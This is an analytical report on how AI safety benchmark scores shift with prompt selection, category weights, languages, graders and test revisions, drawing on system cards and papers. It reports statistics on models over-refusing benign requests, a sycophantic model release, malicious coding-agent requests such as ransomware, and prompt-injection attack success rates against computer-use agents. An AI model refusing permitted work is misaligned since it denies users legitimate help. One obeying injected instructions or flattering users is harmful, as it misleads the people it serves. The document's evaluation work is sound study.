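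Cui and colleagues therefore also released OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that several large models had refused. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the subset and Claude 2.1 refused 99.8%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which refused 11% of OR-Bench in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, refused 69.3% of the Hard subset in Cui and colleagues' tests. The two teams graded refusals differently, but grading is unlikely to account for a difference that large. Either figure could be reported as Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on look-alike prompts, and readers who saw only one would get a very different impression of the model from readers who saw only the other.

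Even prompts that ask for the same thing can differ in difficulty. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, paraphrased 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar sets to make a corpus of about 10,000. They found that models would answer one wording and refuse a close paraphrase. Refusal rates on this corpus ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. They kept only paraphrases that moderation models scored between 0.30 and 0.70 on a combined safety scale from 0 to 1. This filter favours borderline prompts over plainly safe ones, so some of the refusals may be defensible.

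Safety training can make a model less helpful even when the model refuses few prompts on an easier set. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with copies that had their refusal behaviour removed, in English and five other languages. On OR-Bench-Hard, the languages that lost more helpfulness than English also had more extra refusals. On XSTest and the main OR-Bench set, the languages hardly differed in refusals but still differed in helpfulness, mostly because the models' answers were less complete and less practical.

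### Choosing prompts because models refused them

OR-Bench-Hard contains the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models in the tested families refused. Selecting prompts this way raises every model's refusal rate. Cui and colleagues call their results on the subset "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use.

Selecting prompts by which ones models refuse can also bias the comparison against the models used for the selection. Suppose eight models each independently refuse a random 10% of a large set of benign prompts, and the test includes only the prompts that at least three of them refused. Each of the eight refuses about 39% of the remaining prompts, while a ninth model that behaves the same way but wasn't used for the selection still refuses 10%.

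In practice, models tend to refuse the same prompts, so the ninth model's refusal rate would rise too, and the gap would be smaller than if refusals were random. The gap would still favour models that were not used to choose the prompts, including every model released after the subset. Part of any improvement from older to newer models on OR-Bench-Hard may therefore come from the way the prompts were chosen.

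Cui and colleagues found one possible sign of this bias. Llama 2 70B refused slightly less often than the two smaller Llama 2 models on the full set but more often on the Hard subset (96.0%, against 87.4% and 91.0%), and the researchers suggest that their selection method may be the reason. Within the other families, the order of the models was mostly the same on both sets. The largest gaps on the subset are probably at least partly real. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the Hard prompts and GPT-4o refused 6.7%, and Anthropic also found in its own tests that the Claude 3 models refused a lot of benign requests.

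The difficulty of the benign prompts may also help explain a disagreement between studies. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers across 21 models. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing the benign prompts in the Hard subset. The studies used different models and measures, so they are not strictly comparable. But Cui and colleagues deliberately collected prompts close to the boundary, where a general tendency to refuse would probably affect both rates.

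### Fixed and newly generated prompts

Keeping the models that choose the prompts out of the ranking can reduce the selection bias. SSP-Bench, a framework by Deniz and colleagues, uses three separate groups of models. A few small open models give feedback on difficulty while another model generates prompts. A second group determines which prompts go into the final set, and a third group is ranked on it. The separation is imperfect because the second group includes earlier Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the ranking includes later models from those families.

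Deniz and colleagues compared each model's rank on existing, fixed test sets with its rank on the new prompts. For benign prompts they report the compliance rate, the share that the model answers. GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 94.4% to 96.1%, but it fell from third to ninth among the 14 models in their main table because other models' rates rose further. Grok 4, for example, went from 88.3% to 99.6% and from sixth place to third.

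All 14 models complied more often with the new benign prompts than with the old ones, so the new prompts were probably easier. Nine models scored between 96.1% and 100%, and GPT-4o was the lowest of the nine. Saying that GPT-4o "dropped six places" would be true but would make a gap of less than four points sound like a serious weakness.

The new harmful prompts were much harder than the old ones for some models and about as hard for others. GPT-4o's safety score fell from 97.3% to 68.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 93.8% to 51.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 95.6% to 96.9%. The method favours prompts on which models differ, so these scores do not estimate how often GPT-4o would fail on a typical harmful request.

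Across all the models, the fixed and new safety rankings were unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was −0.016. The main reason was the mix of tests in the fixed score, not difficulty. That score averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two that scan its output for harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670.

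### Ambiguous prompts

Many test sets leave out ambiguous prompts, which fall between disguised harmful prompts and benign look-alikes. Röttger and colleagues wrote their safe prompts to be clearly safe and their contrasting prompts to be clearly unsafe. HarmBench, a commonly used set of harmful requests, excludes requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

Anthropic tests such prompts but publishes no rate for them. For the Opus 4.6 card, it examined about 700 exchanges on requests in the grey areas of its usage policy and described the patterns it found. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at directing people to authoritative sources and more cautious with some alarming questions, but it was also quicker to take technical questions at face value. One question that Anthropic uses to test for human trafficking is how a managing agency should structure contracts with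 inexperienced models. Opus 4.6 gave contract advice, while Opus 4.5 raised a concern about the framing. Anthropic preferred Opus 4.5's response and said it would keep working on this behaviour.

These descriptions give readers more information about how the two models differ than a percentage would. But they do not show how often each pattern occurs, and readers cannot compare them with the next card as they can compare rates. They also attract less attention than a headline number. A model could improve on clear-cut prompts and get worse on ambiguous ones while every published rate improved.

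OpenAI's researchers have shown that a report can cover this middle group. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sorted about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users into benign, malicious and dual-use, where dual-use means the user's intent is unclear. They also explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to rely less on outright refusal. The method judges the model's answer, whereas earlier methods judged the user's intent. It multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so an unsafe answer scores zero, while a safe refusal that offers alternatives can still score above zero.

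The method was a response to how sensitive the older models were to wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

GPT-5's reasoning model, which had the new training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models also differed in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues trained two more that differed only in their safety training. The one with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Without dual-use prompts, this second comparison would have shown almost none of the improvement in safety.

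People who compared answers from these two models also preferred the new method's. In 2,000 comparisons on illicit topics, they rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the older method. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the older method's in 30%, with the rest tied.

A third class creates a second boundary to dispute. Yuan and colleagues used a classifier that leans conservative and labels some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so the malicious group seems a little less clear-cut than its name suggests. Weidener and colleagues used stricter criteria for the 15 clearly dangerous prompts in their biology test. Each prompt had to lack any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing and be specific enough that a knowledgeable evaluator would agree it should be refused. Explicit rules like these do not end the disagreement about ambiguous prompts,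 but they let readers see where the line is and redraw it.

### Whether hard prompts are a fairer test

The usual defence of hard test sets is that they give researchers useful information and tend to make a developer's own numbers look worse. A developer who wanted flattering numbers could keep the saturated set. In the Opus 4.6 card, the harder benign prompts revealed a serious weakness in Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that had not shown up in the baseline.

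The same prompts also made the model that Anthropic was launching look the best of the four, although on the baseline it had refused more benign prompts than Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. This is not evidence that Anthropic chose the prompts to get this result. It had a plausible reason for building the set, and it published both sets of results and explained how they differed, so a reader of the card can see the reversal. But someone who saw only the 0.04% quoted would not know that the model's rate on the baseline was 17 times higher.

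The harder set will not stay informative for long either. Opus 4.6 already refused almost none of the benign prompts in it, so the set could show a later model getting worse but has little room to show improvement.

Easy sets remain useful because a failure on them is easy to notice. Anthropic keeps its baseline set partly to catch regressions, where a new model does worse than an older one. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 refused benign prompts unusually often. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts that contained images and reduced it with further training. Failures on easy harmful prompts can also be the most serious, since they mean a user can get dangerous help just by asking. If a model's failure rate on explicit requests rose from 0.1% to 1%, a saturated set would show a tenfold increase. On a set of hard prompts where the model already fails 20% of the time, the same 0.9-point rise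 could be mistaken for noise.

Hard sets are also more likely to contain harmful prompts mislabelled as benign, because their benign prompts look more like harmful ones. Cui and colleagues estimated that if 10% of their generated prompts were toxic before filtering, about 1.8% would still be toxic afterwards. They put the true starting share below 10%, so the final figure should be lower. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole Hard subset contains. Safe models refuse toxic prompts, so choosing the prompts that several models refused would tend to pick out the mislabelled ones, unless a further check removed them. Models that correctly refused those prompts would then be counted as over-refusing.

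*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combines 500 prompts from the Hard subset with four collections of harmful requests, and describes all five sources as benchmarks for evaluating harmful content generation. Cui and colleagues had labelled those 500 prompts, about a quarter of the 1,946 total, as safe. Refusing one counts as a mistake on OR-Bench but would count as the correct response in an ordinary test of harmful requests.

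Checking a sample of labels by hand can show how serious labeling errors are. Deniz and colleagues had two people independently label 200 items from each of their safety and over-refusal sets. Both people agreed with the automatic label on 99.0% of the over-refusal items and 93.5% of the safety items. On a set where the best models refuse 0.04% of benign prompts, a 1% label error rate would be 25 times their refusal rate.

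## The categories of harm and the weight each gets

Harmful prompts also differ in the kind of harm they involve, such as fraud, self-harm or biological weapons. Test designers decide which kinds to include and how many prompts to write for each. In a pooled average, those decisions set how much each kind of harm counts. If category 1 holds a share w₁ of the prompts and the model fails a share f₁ of them, and so on through the list, then:

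overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The harmless response rate is 100% minus this sum. The weights add up to 1, so adding prompts to one category lowers the weight of all the others, and a category the designers leave out has a weight of zero.

### A new category in the Mythos Preview card

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It still ran its usual tests of harmful requests, but with three changes to the categories. It added a category for illegal and controlled substances. It split a test on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating into two. It merged its tests on child grooming and sexualisation into one on child sexual abuse and exploitation.

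The table compares the new model with two earlier ones. The baseline set includes the substances prompts, but the harder set, which Anthropic had built for an earlier card, does not.

| Model | Harmless responses, baseline set | Harmless responses, harder set | Over-refusal, baseline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 99.14% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.53% | 99.27% | 0.41% |
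| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 99.19% | 0.71% |

On the baseline set, Mythos Preview failed 2.16% of the harmful prompts and Opus 4.6 failed 0.73%, so the newer model looks about three times as likely to help with something harmful. Anthropic attributes almost all of the difference to the new category, substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. On the harder set, the two models were 0.05 points apart, well within the margins of error.

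The harder set supports Anthropic's explanation, but it differs from the baseline in other ways too. It is only in English, and on the English part of the baseline the gap between the two models was 0.73 points, about half the gap across all languages. Language could therefore explain about half of the narrowing, and the lack of prompts about substances could explain the rest.

Arithmetic offers another check. Suppose the baseline set has 16 categories of equal size, the number of policy areas that Anthropic gives in its September card for Fable 5.1. A 20-point gap in one of them would move the total by:

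20 × 1/16 = 1.25 points

The actual gap between the two totals was 1.43 points, so one category could account for nearly all of it. This is only an illustration, because the April card lists 1,000 prompts per category for the harder set but gives no number for the baseline.

The published figures limit how large the substances category can be. Mythos Preview failed at least a quarter of the substances prompts but only 2.16% of all prompts, so substances can make up no more than about 8.6% of the set. If "more than 25%" means between 25% and 30%, the two models' failure rates in that category differed by 20 to 30 points. The category would then need between 4.8% and 7.2% of the prompts to produce the whole gap between the models' total failure rates. Equal weights would give each of the sixteen categories 6.25%, so equal weighting is plausible.

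With equal weights and failure rates of exactly 25% and 5%, substances would account for about 72% of all Mythos Preview's failures. On the other 15 categories, the two models would score about 99.4% and 99.6%. The overall score also depends on how many substances prompts there are. Answering each prompt the same way, Mythos Preview would have scored about 98.6% if Anthropic had written half as many and about 96.5% if it had written twice as many.

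### Substances in later cards

The substances category continued to affect scores in later cards. In the September card, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 on the API, and Anthropic attributed most of the gap to substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas have equal weight, substances could account for more than half of the gap only if Fable 5.1's failure rate on those prompts was at least 13 percentage points higher than Opus 5's. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

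In all three cards, a new model scored lower than an older one largely because of one category. Anthropic grades harm-reduction advice so strictly that the category's score reflects the grader's strictness as well as the model's behaviour. A looser rule about procedural detail could raise the total as much as a real improvement in the model would.

A single rate can also hide a failure that nearly everyone would consider serious. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of the child safety prompts. If a later model's rate on those prompts fell to 95%, and they had a weight of one-sixteenth, the overall rate would drop by about 0.31 points. That is less than half the 0.73-point margin of error Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1's total. Anthropic guards against this by reporting child safety separately.

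Anthropic reports a separate rate for each area of risk in long conversations. Each area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across areas. Through the API, Fable 5.1 performed about as well in these conversations as Mythos 5, the preceding model, but did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. An average over all the areas could easily have hidden those three declines.

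### Copyright in HarmBench

HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that excludes ambiguous ones, has 400 text prompts, and 100 of them ask for copyrighted material. Copyright therefore makes up a quarter of a score pooled across all the prompts, nearly twice the share of chemical and biological weapons, which have 56 prompts.

It is also the category where graders are least consistent. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers to all 400 prompts from six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each one as harmful or not. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. They differed in wording, in whether the grader first broke the answer into separate claims, and in whether they cast the grader as an expert. The table shows the difference in each category's harmful rate between the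 version that gave the lowest rate and the one that gave the highest. The last column multiplies that difference by the category's share of the prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Share of set | Swing in harmful rate (points) | Most it could move the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 17% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 16% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
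| Misinformation | 65 | 16% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 14% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General harm | 22 | 6% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The average harmful rate across the six models was 5.7% under the most lenient instructions and 17.6% under the strictest. Copyright could account for up to 9.9 points of that 12-point difference, and the other six categories together for at most 2.7. If HarmBench gave its seven categories equal weight, copyright could change the total by at most 5.7 points.

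Zhang suggests that copyright is so sensitive because people disagree about what counts as harm there, such as whether a paraphrase of a protected text qualifies. In the harassment category, by contrast, the grader marked no model's answers as harmful under any version, so those 25 prompts raised every model's score equally.

The instructions also changed the order of some models. Under one version, the grader marked 7.9% of GLM-5's answers as harmful and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Under another, the figures were 15.0% and 16.8%. Models with larger differences between them stayed in the same order, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve versions.

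Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate, used one answer per prompt, and relied on one grader for the main experiment. The copyright result also depends on a language model doing the grading. HarmBench itself checks for copyrighted text by matching the output against the original, which leaves much less room for interpretation. Still, anyone who runs HarmBench with a general-purpose grader gives a quarter of the weight to copyright, the category on which that grader is least stable.

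### Equal weights depend on the list

A test designer can avoid HarmBench's imbalance by writing the same number of prompts for every category. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) did so in *SORRY-Bench*, which has 440 harmful prompts, ten in each of 44 categories. They had looked at ten earlier test sets and found that prompts about self-harm were less than a third as common as prompts about fraud. Good results on fraud could therefore hide a model's weakness on self-harm.

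Every category in this design has the same weight, 1/44 or 2.3% of the score, so groups with more categories count for more. The list has 19 categories of crime and civil wrong and only five of hate speech, which make up 43% and 11% of the score respectively. Someone who thought hate speech deserved more weight could divide it into more categories, without adding prompts to any other category.

Anthropic's changes in April could have had this effect. If its policy areas all weigh the same and the February set had 15 of them, the combined area for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating would have made up one-fifteenth of the score, or 6.7%. After Anthropic split it, the two areas would together have made up two-sixteenths, or 12.5%. Merging the child safety tests would have reduced their weight. Anthropic said it merged them to match a revised internal policy and to widen coverage, and it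 may have made both changes without thinking of them as reweighting the score.

A long list of equal categories also leaves few prompts for each. With ten prompts, one answer moves a category's rate by ten percentage points. A model that fails 10% of the requests in a category would still pass all ten prompts about a third of the time. SORRY-Bench is therefore better at keeping one category from dominating the total than at measuring any one category precisely.

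The AILuminate test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, uses a shorter list of twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and intellectual property. MLCommons gives each assistant an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. The overall grade depends on how often the assistant's answers break the rules compared with a reference system's. A defamatory answer therefore lowers the overall grade as much as one that helps with a weapon, but a buyer who cares about only one of these hazards can check its separate grade.

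### Languages as categories

Test designers choose which languages to include and how many prompts each gets, just as they do with categories of harm. Anthropic ran its baseline prompts in seven languages and published a rate for each language, though not for each category of harm. For all three models, the overall rate matches the simple average of the seven language rates to two decimal places, so each language counts for one-seventh of the score.

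| Language | Opus 4.6, harmless responses | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Mythos Preview, harmless responses | Mythos Preview, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.37% | 0.39% | 97.64% | 0.03% |
| Arabic | 99.71% | 1.09% | 97.90% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 99.36% | 0.57% | 97.53% | 0.08% |
| French | 99.16% | 0.61% | 97.78% | 0.04% |
| Korean | 99.51% | 0.81% | 98.01% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 99.20% | 0.40% | 97.97% | 0.05% |
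| Hindi | 99.59% | 1.11% | 98.06% | 0.06% |

Opus 4.6 was more cautious in Arabic and Hindi than in English. It failed 1.63% of the harmful prompts in English and 0.29% in Arabic, but it refused nearly three times as many benign prompts in Arabic as in English. Its overall over-refusal rate was 0.71%. That figure doesn't describe Hindi or English speakers well, because the model refused 1.11% of benign requests in Hindi and 0.39% in English. Mythos Preview behaved much the same in every language, so the choice of languages hardly affects its score.

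The choice of test language affects the comparison between the two models. On harmful prompts, Opus 4.6 led by 0.73 points in English and by 1.83 points in Chinese. A developer who tested only in English would therefore report less than half the gap reported by one who tested only in Chinese.

The mix of languages in a test set can decide which model looks better. In Anthropic's February card, Opus 4.6 refused fewer benign baseline prompts than Opus 4.5 across all languages (0.68% against 0.83%) but more in English (0.37% against 0.22%). If the seven languages had equal shares in that set too, English made up 14% of the prompts, and the average refusal rate over the other six was about 0.73% for Opus 4.6 and 0.93% for Opus 4.5. At those rates, the two models would tie if English made up about 57% of the prompts. With a larger share of English, which a test set matched to a mostly English-speaking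 customer base might have, Opus 4.5 would look less prone to refuse.

Equal shares are defensible for a product with users around the world, and they keep English from dominating. But the seven languages were also selected, and Spanish, with hundreds of millions of speakers, has a weight of zero.

The overall rate in the April card also gives equal weight to results with and without extended thinking. Mythos Preview scored 98.33% without thinking and 97.35% with it, while Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% in both modes. For a user who always leaves thinking on, the gap between the models would be 1.92 points, compared with 1.43 in the overall rate.

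### Candour and severity

Anthropic's new category made its newest model look worse, and a developer that wanted a better score could have left it out. Anthropic said that it added the category to drive and measure improvement, including in future models for general release. It also reran the two older models on the new prompts, so that all three scores covered the same categories, and told readers which category caused the drop. It had already added policy areas between its cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. This is good evidence of candour, even if low scores were less damaging to publish for a model that few people could use than they would have been for a consumer product. Anthropic kept the category in the cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two generally released models that also did badly on it.

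The old list wasn't neutral either, because before April the baseline set had no category for illegal substances. A model could have become much more willing to explain drug doses without losing any points on that set. Critics who say the new category distorts the comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in effect prefer a weight of zero to a weight of about one-sixteenth. That preference may be reasonable for a model that only cybersecurity partners can use, but the critics need to explain why.

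Weighting each category by how often users make that kind of request would bring the total closer to the failure rate in ordinary use, but requests about biological weapons are probably so rare that a model could fail all of them and barely lower its score. Equal weights make the rare categories count for more, but they also make a copyright failure count as much as a weapons failure.

Severity weights address that problem by counting worse harms more. Suppose a test has two equal categories, illegal substances and biological weapons. Model P fails 20% of the substances prompts and none of the weapons prompts. Model Q fails 4% of the substances prompts and 2% of the weapons prompts. If every failure counts the same, P fails 10% of the test and Q fails 3%, so Q looks much safer. If a weapons failure instead counts k times as much as a substances failure, P's penalty is proportional to 20 and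 Q's to 4 + 2k, which are equal when k is 8. Anyone who thinks that helping with a biological weapon is more than eight times as bad as giving careless advice about drugs should prefer P.

Weighting failures by severity would shrink the gap in the April comparison but not reverse it. In the illustration with 16 equal categories, the failure rates on substances are 25% for Mythos Preview and 5% for Opus 4.6. If a substances failure counted a quarter as much as any other failure, the gap would fall from 1.43 points to about 0.5. Opus 4.6 would still lead because, at those assumed rates, it also did slightly better on the other 15 categories.

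Severity also varies within a category. Fable 5.1's advice on safer injection, for example, was a less serious failure than naming the dose would have been, but a single weight for the whole category counts both equally. To distinguish them, the grader would have to score each answer by how much harm it could do, and the result would then depend even more on the grader's instructions.

A developer who chooses the severity weights after seeing the results can lower the weight of whichever category its model failed. A weight of one-quarter for illegal substances might reflect a sincere view that drug advice does less damage than help with weapons or child abuse, but it would also have removed almost two-thirds of the gap in Mythos Preview's least favorable comparison.

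## Replacing the test set between one report and the next

Between one model and the next, developers add test prompts, categories and languages, and they rewrite the instructions for their graders. The new model's card then reports the rate from this different test under the same name as before.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an over-refusal rate of 0.23% in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it reported a rate of 0.68% for the model's successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added prompts and a language to the test between the two reports, so the threefold difference does not show that the new model refused more benign requests. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the updated test, where it refused 0.83% of benign prompts, more than Opus 4.6 did.

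Let S(M, T) be the score of model M on test T. The difference between the two cards is then:

S(new, T₂) − S(old, T₁) = [S(new, T₂) − S(old, T₂)] + [S(old, T₂) − S(old, T₁)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two models' scores on the new test. The second is the change in the old model's score caused by switching tests. Here the apparent rise of 0.45 points combines a fall of 0.15 from the change of model with a rise of 0.60 from the change of test. Separating the two requires S(old, T₂), the old model's score on the new test.

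### One model, several scores

The table shows harmless response rates on single requests for seven Claude models, as reported in the cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, in that order. The July and September 2026 figures are for the API without a system prompt.

| Model | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | July 2026 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
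| Languages in the test | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 99.14% | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% | 98.87% | 97.95% | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 99.31% | 98.70% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 99.78% | 99.69% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 99.64% | 99.27% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | – | – | 96.94% | 96.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | – | 96.34% | 96.34% |

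Sonnet 4.5 failed 0.71% of the harmful prompts in its own card and 2.05% five months later, nearly three times as many.

The November change is the easiest to trace, because Anthropic translated the same English prompts into five more languages. The English scores hardly moved. Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.29% to 99.31%, and Opus 4.1 stayed at 98.76%. The new languages nevertheless reversed the order of the two models. In September, Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.5 a statistically significant improvement on Opus 4.1. In November Opus 4.1 was ahead, because it did better in all five of the other languages. (Sonnet 4.5's six language rates average 98.73%, slightly below the published total of 98.87%, so one of its figures may contain an error. The order is the same either way.)

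For the February card, Anthropic added Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives. Adding Hindi didn't change Sonnet 4.5's average, which was also 97.95% over the other six languages. The new prompts are more likely to have lowered the average, since the English rate also dropped, from 99.31% to 98.60%. If explosives made up one-fifteenth of the set and nothing else changed, a failure rate of about 15% on those prompts would explain the whole drop in the average.

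The same update lowered Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.92 points, Haiku 4.5's by 0.61 and Opus 4.5's by 0.09. Readers therefore cannot convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount.

Opus 4.6's score on the baseline set fell by 0.37 points in April, after Anthropic added the category on illegal substances and reorganised two others. These changes, rather than chance, almost certainly caused the fall. When Anthropic reran the harder set from the Opus 4.6 card with fewer prompts per category, the model scored 99.19%, compared with 99.18% the first time.

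Anthropic explained the April changes in the text above its tables, but its captions are less helpful. In the February captions, it attributed differences from earlier cards to new prompts and languages. In the April captions, it mentioned only "routine evaluation updates", and it used that phrase under both the baseline results and the harder set, although only the baseline test had changed.

Some scores stay the same from one system card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 reported 98.76% for that model and 97.27% for Opus 4, and the Sonnet 4.5 card a month later repeated both figures and their margins of error. Anthropic probably reprinted the old results, as it may also have done for Opus 5 and Fable 5 in September 2026. Reprinting saves work and does no harm if the test is the same.

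The biggest drop in the table is between the April and July columns. Opus 4.6 failed 0.73% of the harmful prompts in April, and Opus 5 failed 3.66% in July, five times as many. No model appears in both cards, so we can't tell from the two cards alone how much of the rise comes from the test. In June, Anthropic said Fable 5 performed similarly to its previous models on requests of this kind, but Fable 5 failed 3.06% of the prompts in July, four times Opus 4.6's rate in April. Anthropic would be unlikely to call those results similar if both models had taken the same test, so the test probably got harder for Claude models in the spring.

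### Changes in settings and graders

Test conditions can change even if the prompts do not. Up to April 2026, Anthropic's cards listed separate rates with and without extended thinking, and their average. For Mythos Preview, the rate with thinking came from a newer "adaptive" mode, in which the model controls how long it reasons.

By July, Anthropic was reporting separate rates for the API and claude.ai. The API rate pools both thinking settings if a model offers both, and the claude.ai rate is measured with the production system prompt. Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 on both the API (96.34% against 97.46%) and claude.ai (98.54% against 98.79%). Someone who compared Opus 4.8's API rate with Opus 5's claude.ai rate would see a gain of more than a percentage point.

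A new grader can change a score even when the prompts and the model stay the same. For the April card, Anthropic updated its grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, partly to check whether the model referred people to crisis services. In February, it had corrected grading errors in an outside test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It warned that the new figures might differ from those in earlier cards.

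### Twelve new requests in the Claude Code test

In February, Anthropic tested its models on 49 malicious requests to Claude Code, its coding agent. Opus 4.6 refused 83.20% of the time without safeguards. It refused 99.59% of the time with two safeguards: Claude Code's system prompt and a reminder, shown when the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. For the April card, Anthropic added 12 harder requests and reported a refusal rate of 83.31% for Opus 4.6.

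Opus 4.6 had lost 16 points, although the figures 83.20% and 83.31% are so close that a reader might think nothing had changed. Anthropic now runs the whole test with the system prompt, so the February figure to compare is 99.59%. Anthropic had also dropped the file reminder for Opus 4.6 after finding that it added no protection.

If Opus 4.6 still refused the 49 old requests at its February rate, its refusal rate x on the twelve new ones follows from:

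(49 × 99.59% + 12x) / 61 = 83.31%, so x ≈ 17%

A model that had refused almost everything thus refused only about one in six of the new requests. This fits Anthropic's explanation that earlier models scored lower because they did not consistently refuse the new requests to create ransomware. Opus 4.6's success rate on sensitive but permitted requests, for which Anthropic mentions no new cases, fell only from 95.59% to 93.84%.

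On the same test, Mythos Preview failed to refuse malicious requests about a fifth as often as Opus 4.6. It appears to fail eight times as often when its 96.72% refusal rate from April is compared with Opus 4.6's 99.59% from February, because the test changed between the two reports. In the formula, the apparent loss of 2.87 points is a gain of 13.41 from the model and a loss of 16.28 from the test.

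### OpenAI's two test sets

OpenAI went further and prepared to replace a whole test set. In its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly. It called the set relatively saturated and planned to stop publishing it soon. The replacement was Production Benchmarks, a set OpenAI had first used for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. Both sets cover several languages, and OpenAI scored both with its pass-or-fail metric, not_unsafe. The conversations in the new set are harder, and each includes several messages between the user and the model.

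In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published results for both sets and compared each GPT-5 model with its predecessor. On the standard set, GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 differed slightly on requests about personal data, which OpenAI put down to chance. On the new set, GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI attributed the gains to its new safety training and promised to work on the two categories that got worse.

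The new scores were also much lower. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.724, meaning more than a quarter of its answers were unsafe, and OpenAI described gpt-5-main's result as similar. Readers used to near-perfect scores might have thought GPT-5 was far less safe than earlier models. OpenAI prevented that mistake by warning that the new set would produce lower scores and by running the older models on it.

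Such comparisons depend on the old model staying the same, but OpenAI notes that its scores for live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, then withdrew it. When one name covers several versions, S(old, T₂) and S(old, T₁) may come from slightly different models.

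OpenAI described the new conversations as both "representative of production data" and deliberately challenging. Both can be true if the conversations resemble real ones in form and subject but contain far more difficult cases than ordinary traffic. Still, a reader could easily take 0.724 to mean that 28% of ordinary answers in that category are unsafe. OpenAI's more recent warning that its error rates do not represent average traffic is clearer.

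### Running both models on both tests

A developer can prevent most of these misreadings by running its older models on the new test. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, which is why the comparisons above are possible. Publishing the new model's score on the old test for one more release also helps, because the difference between two models can depend on the test.

In February, Anthropic replaced the attacker in its test of prompt injection on agents that operate a computer. The attacker, an automated system from the security firm Gray Swan, refines its attacks over many attempts. The old version never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Anthropic and Gray Swan prepared a stronger one. Anthropic gave the results for both and announced that later reports would use only the stronger attacker. The table shows attack success rates without extended thinking or added safeguards.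 Lower rates are better.

| Attacker | Attempts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 0.71% | 0.29% |
| Old | 200 | 28.6% | 7.14% |
| Stronger | 1 | 35.4% | 20.0% |
| Stronger | 200 | 85.7% | 85.7% |

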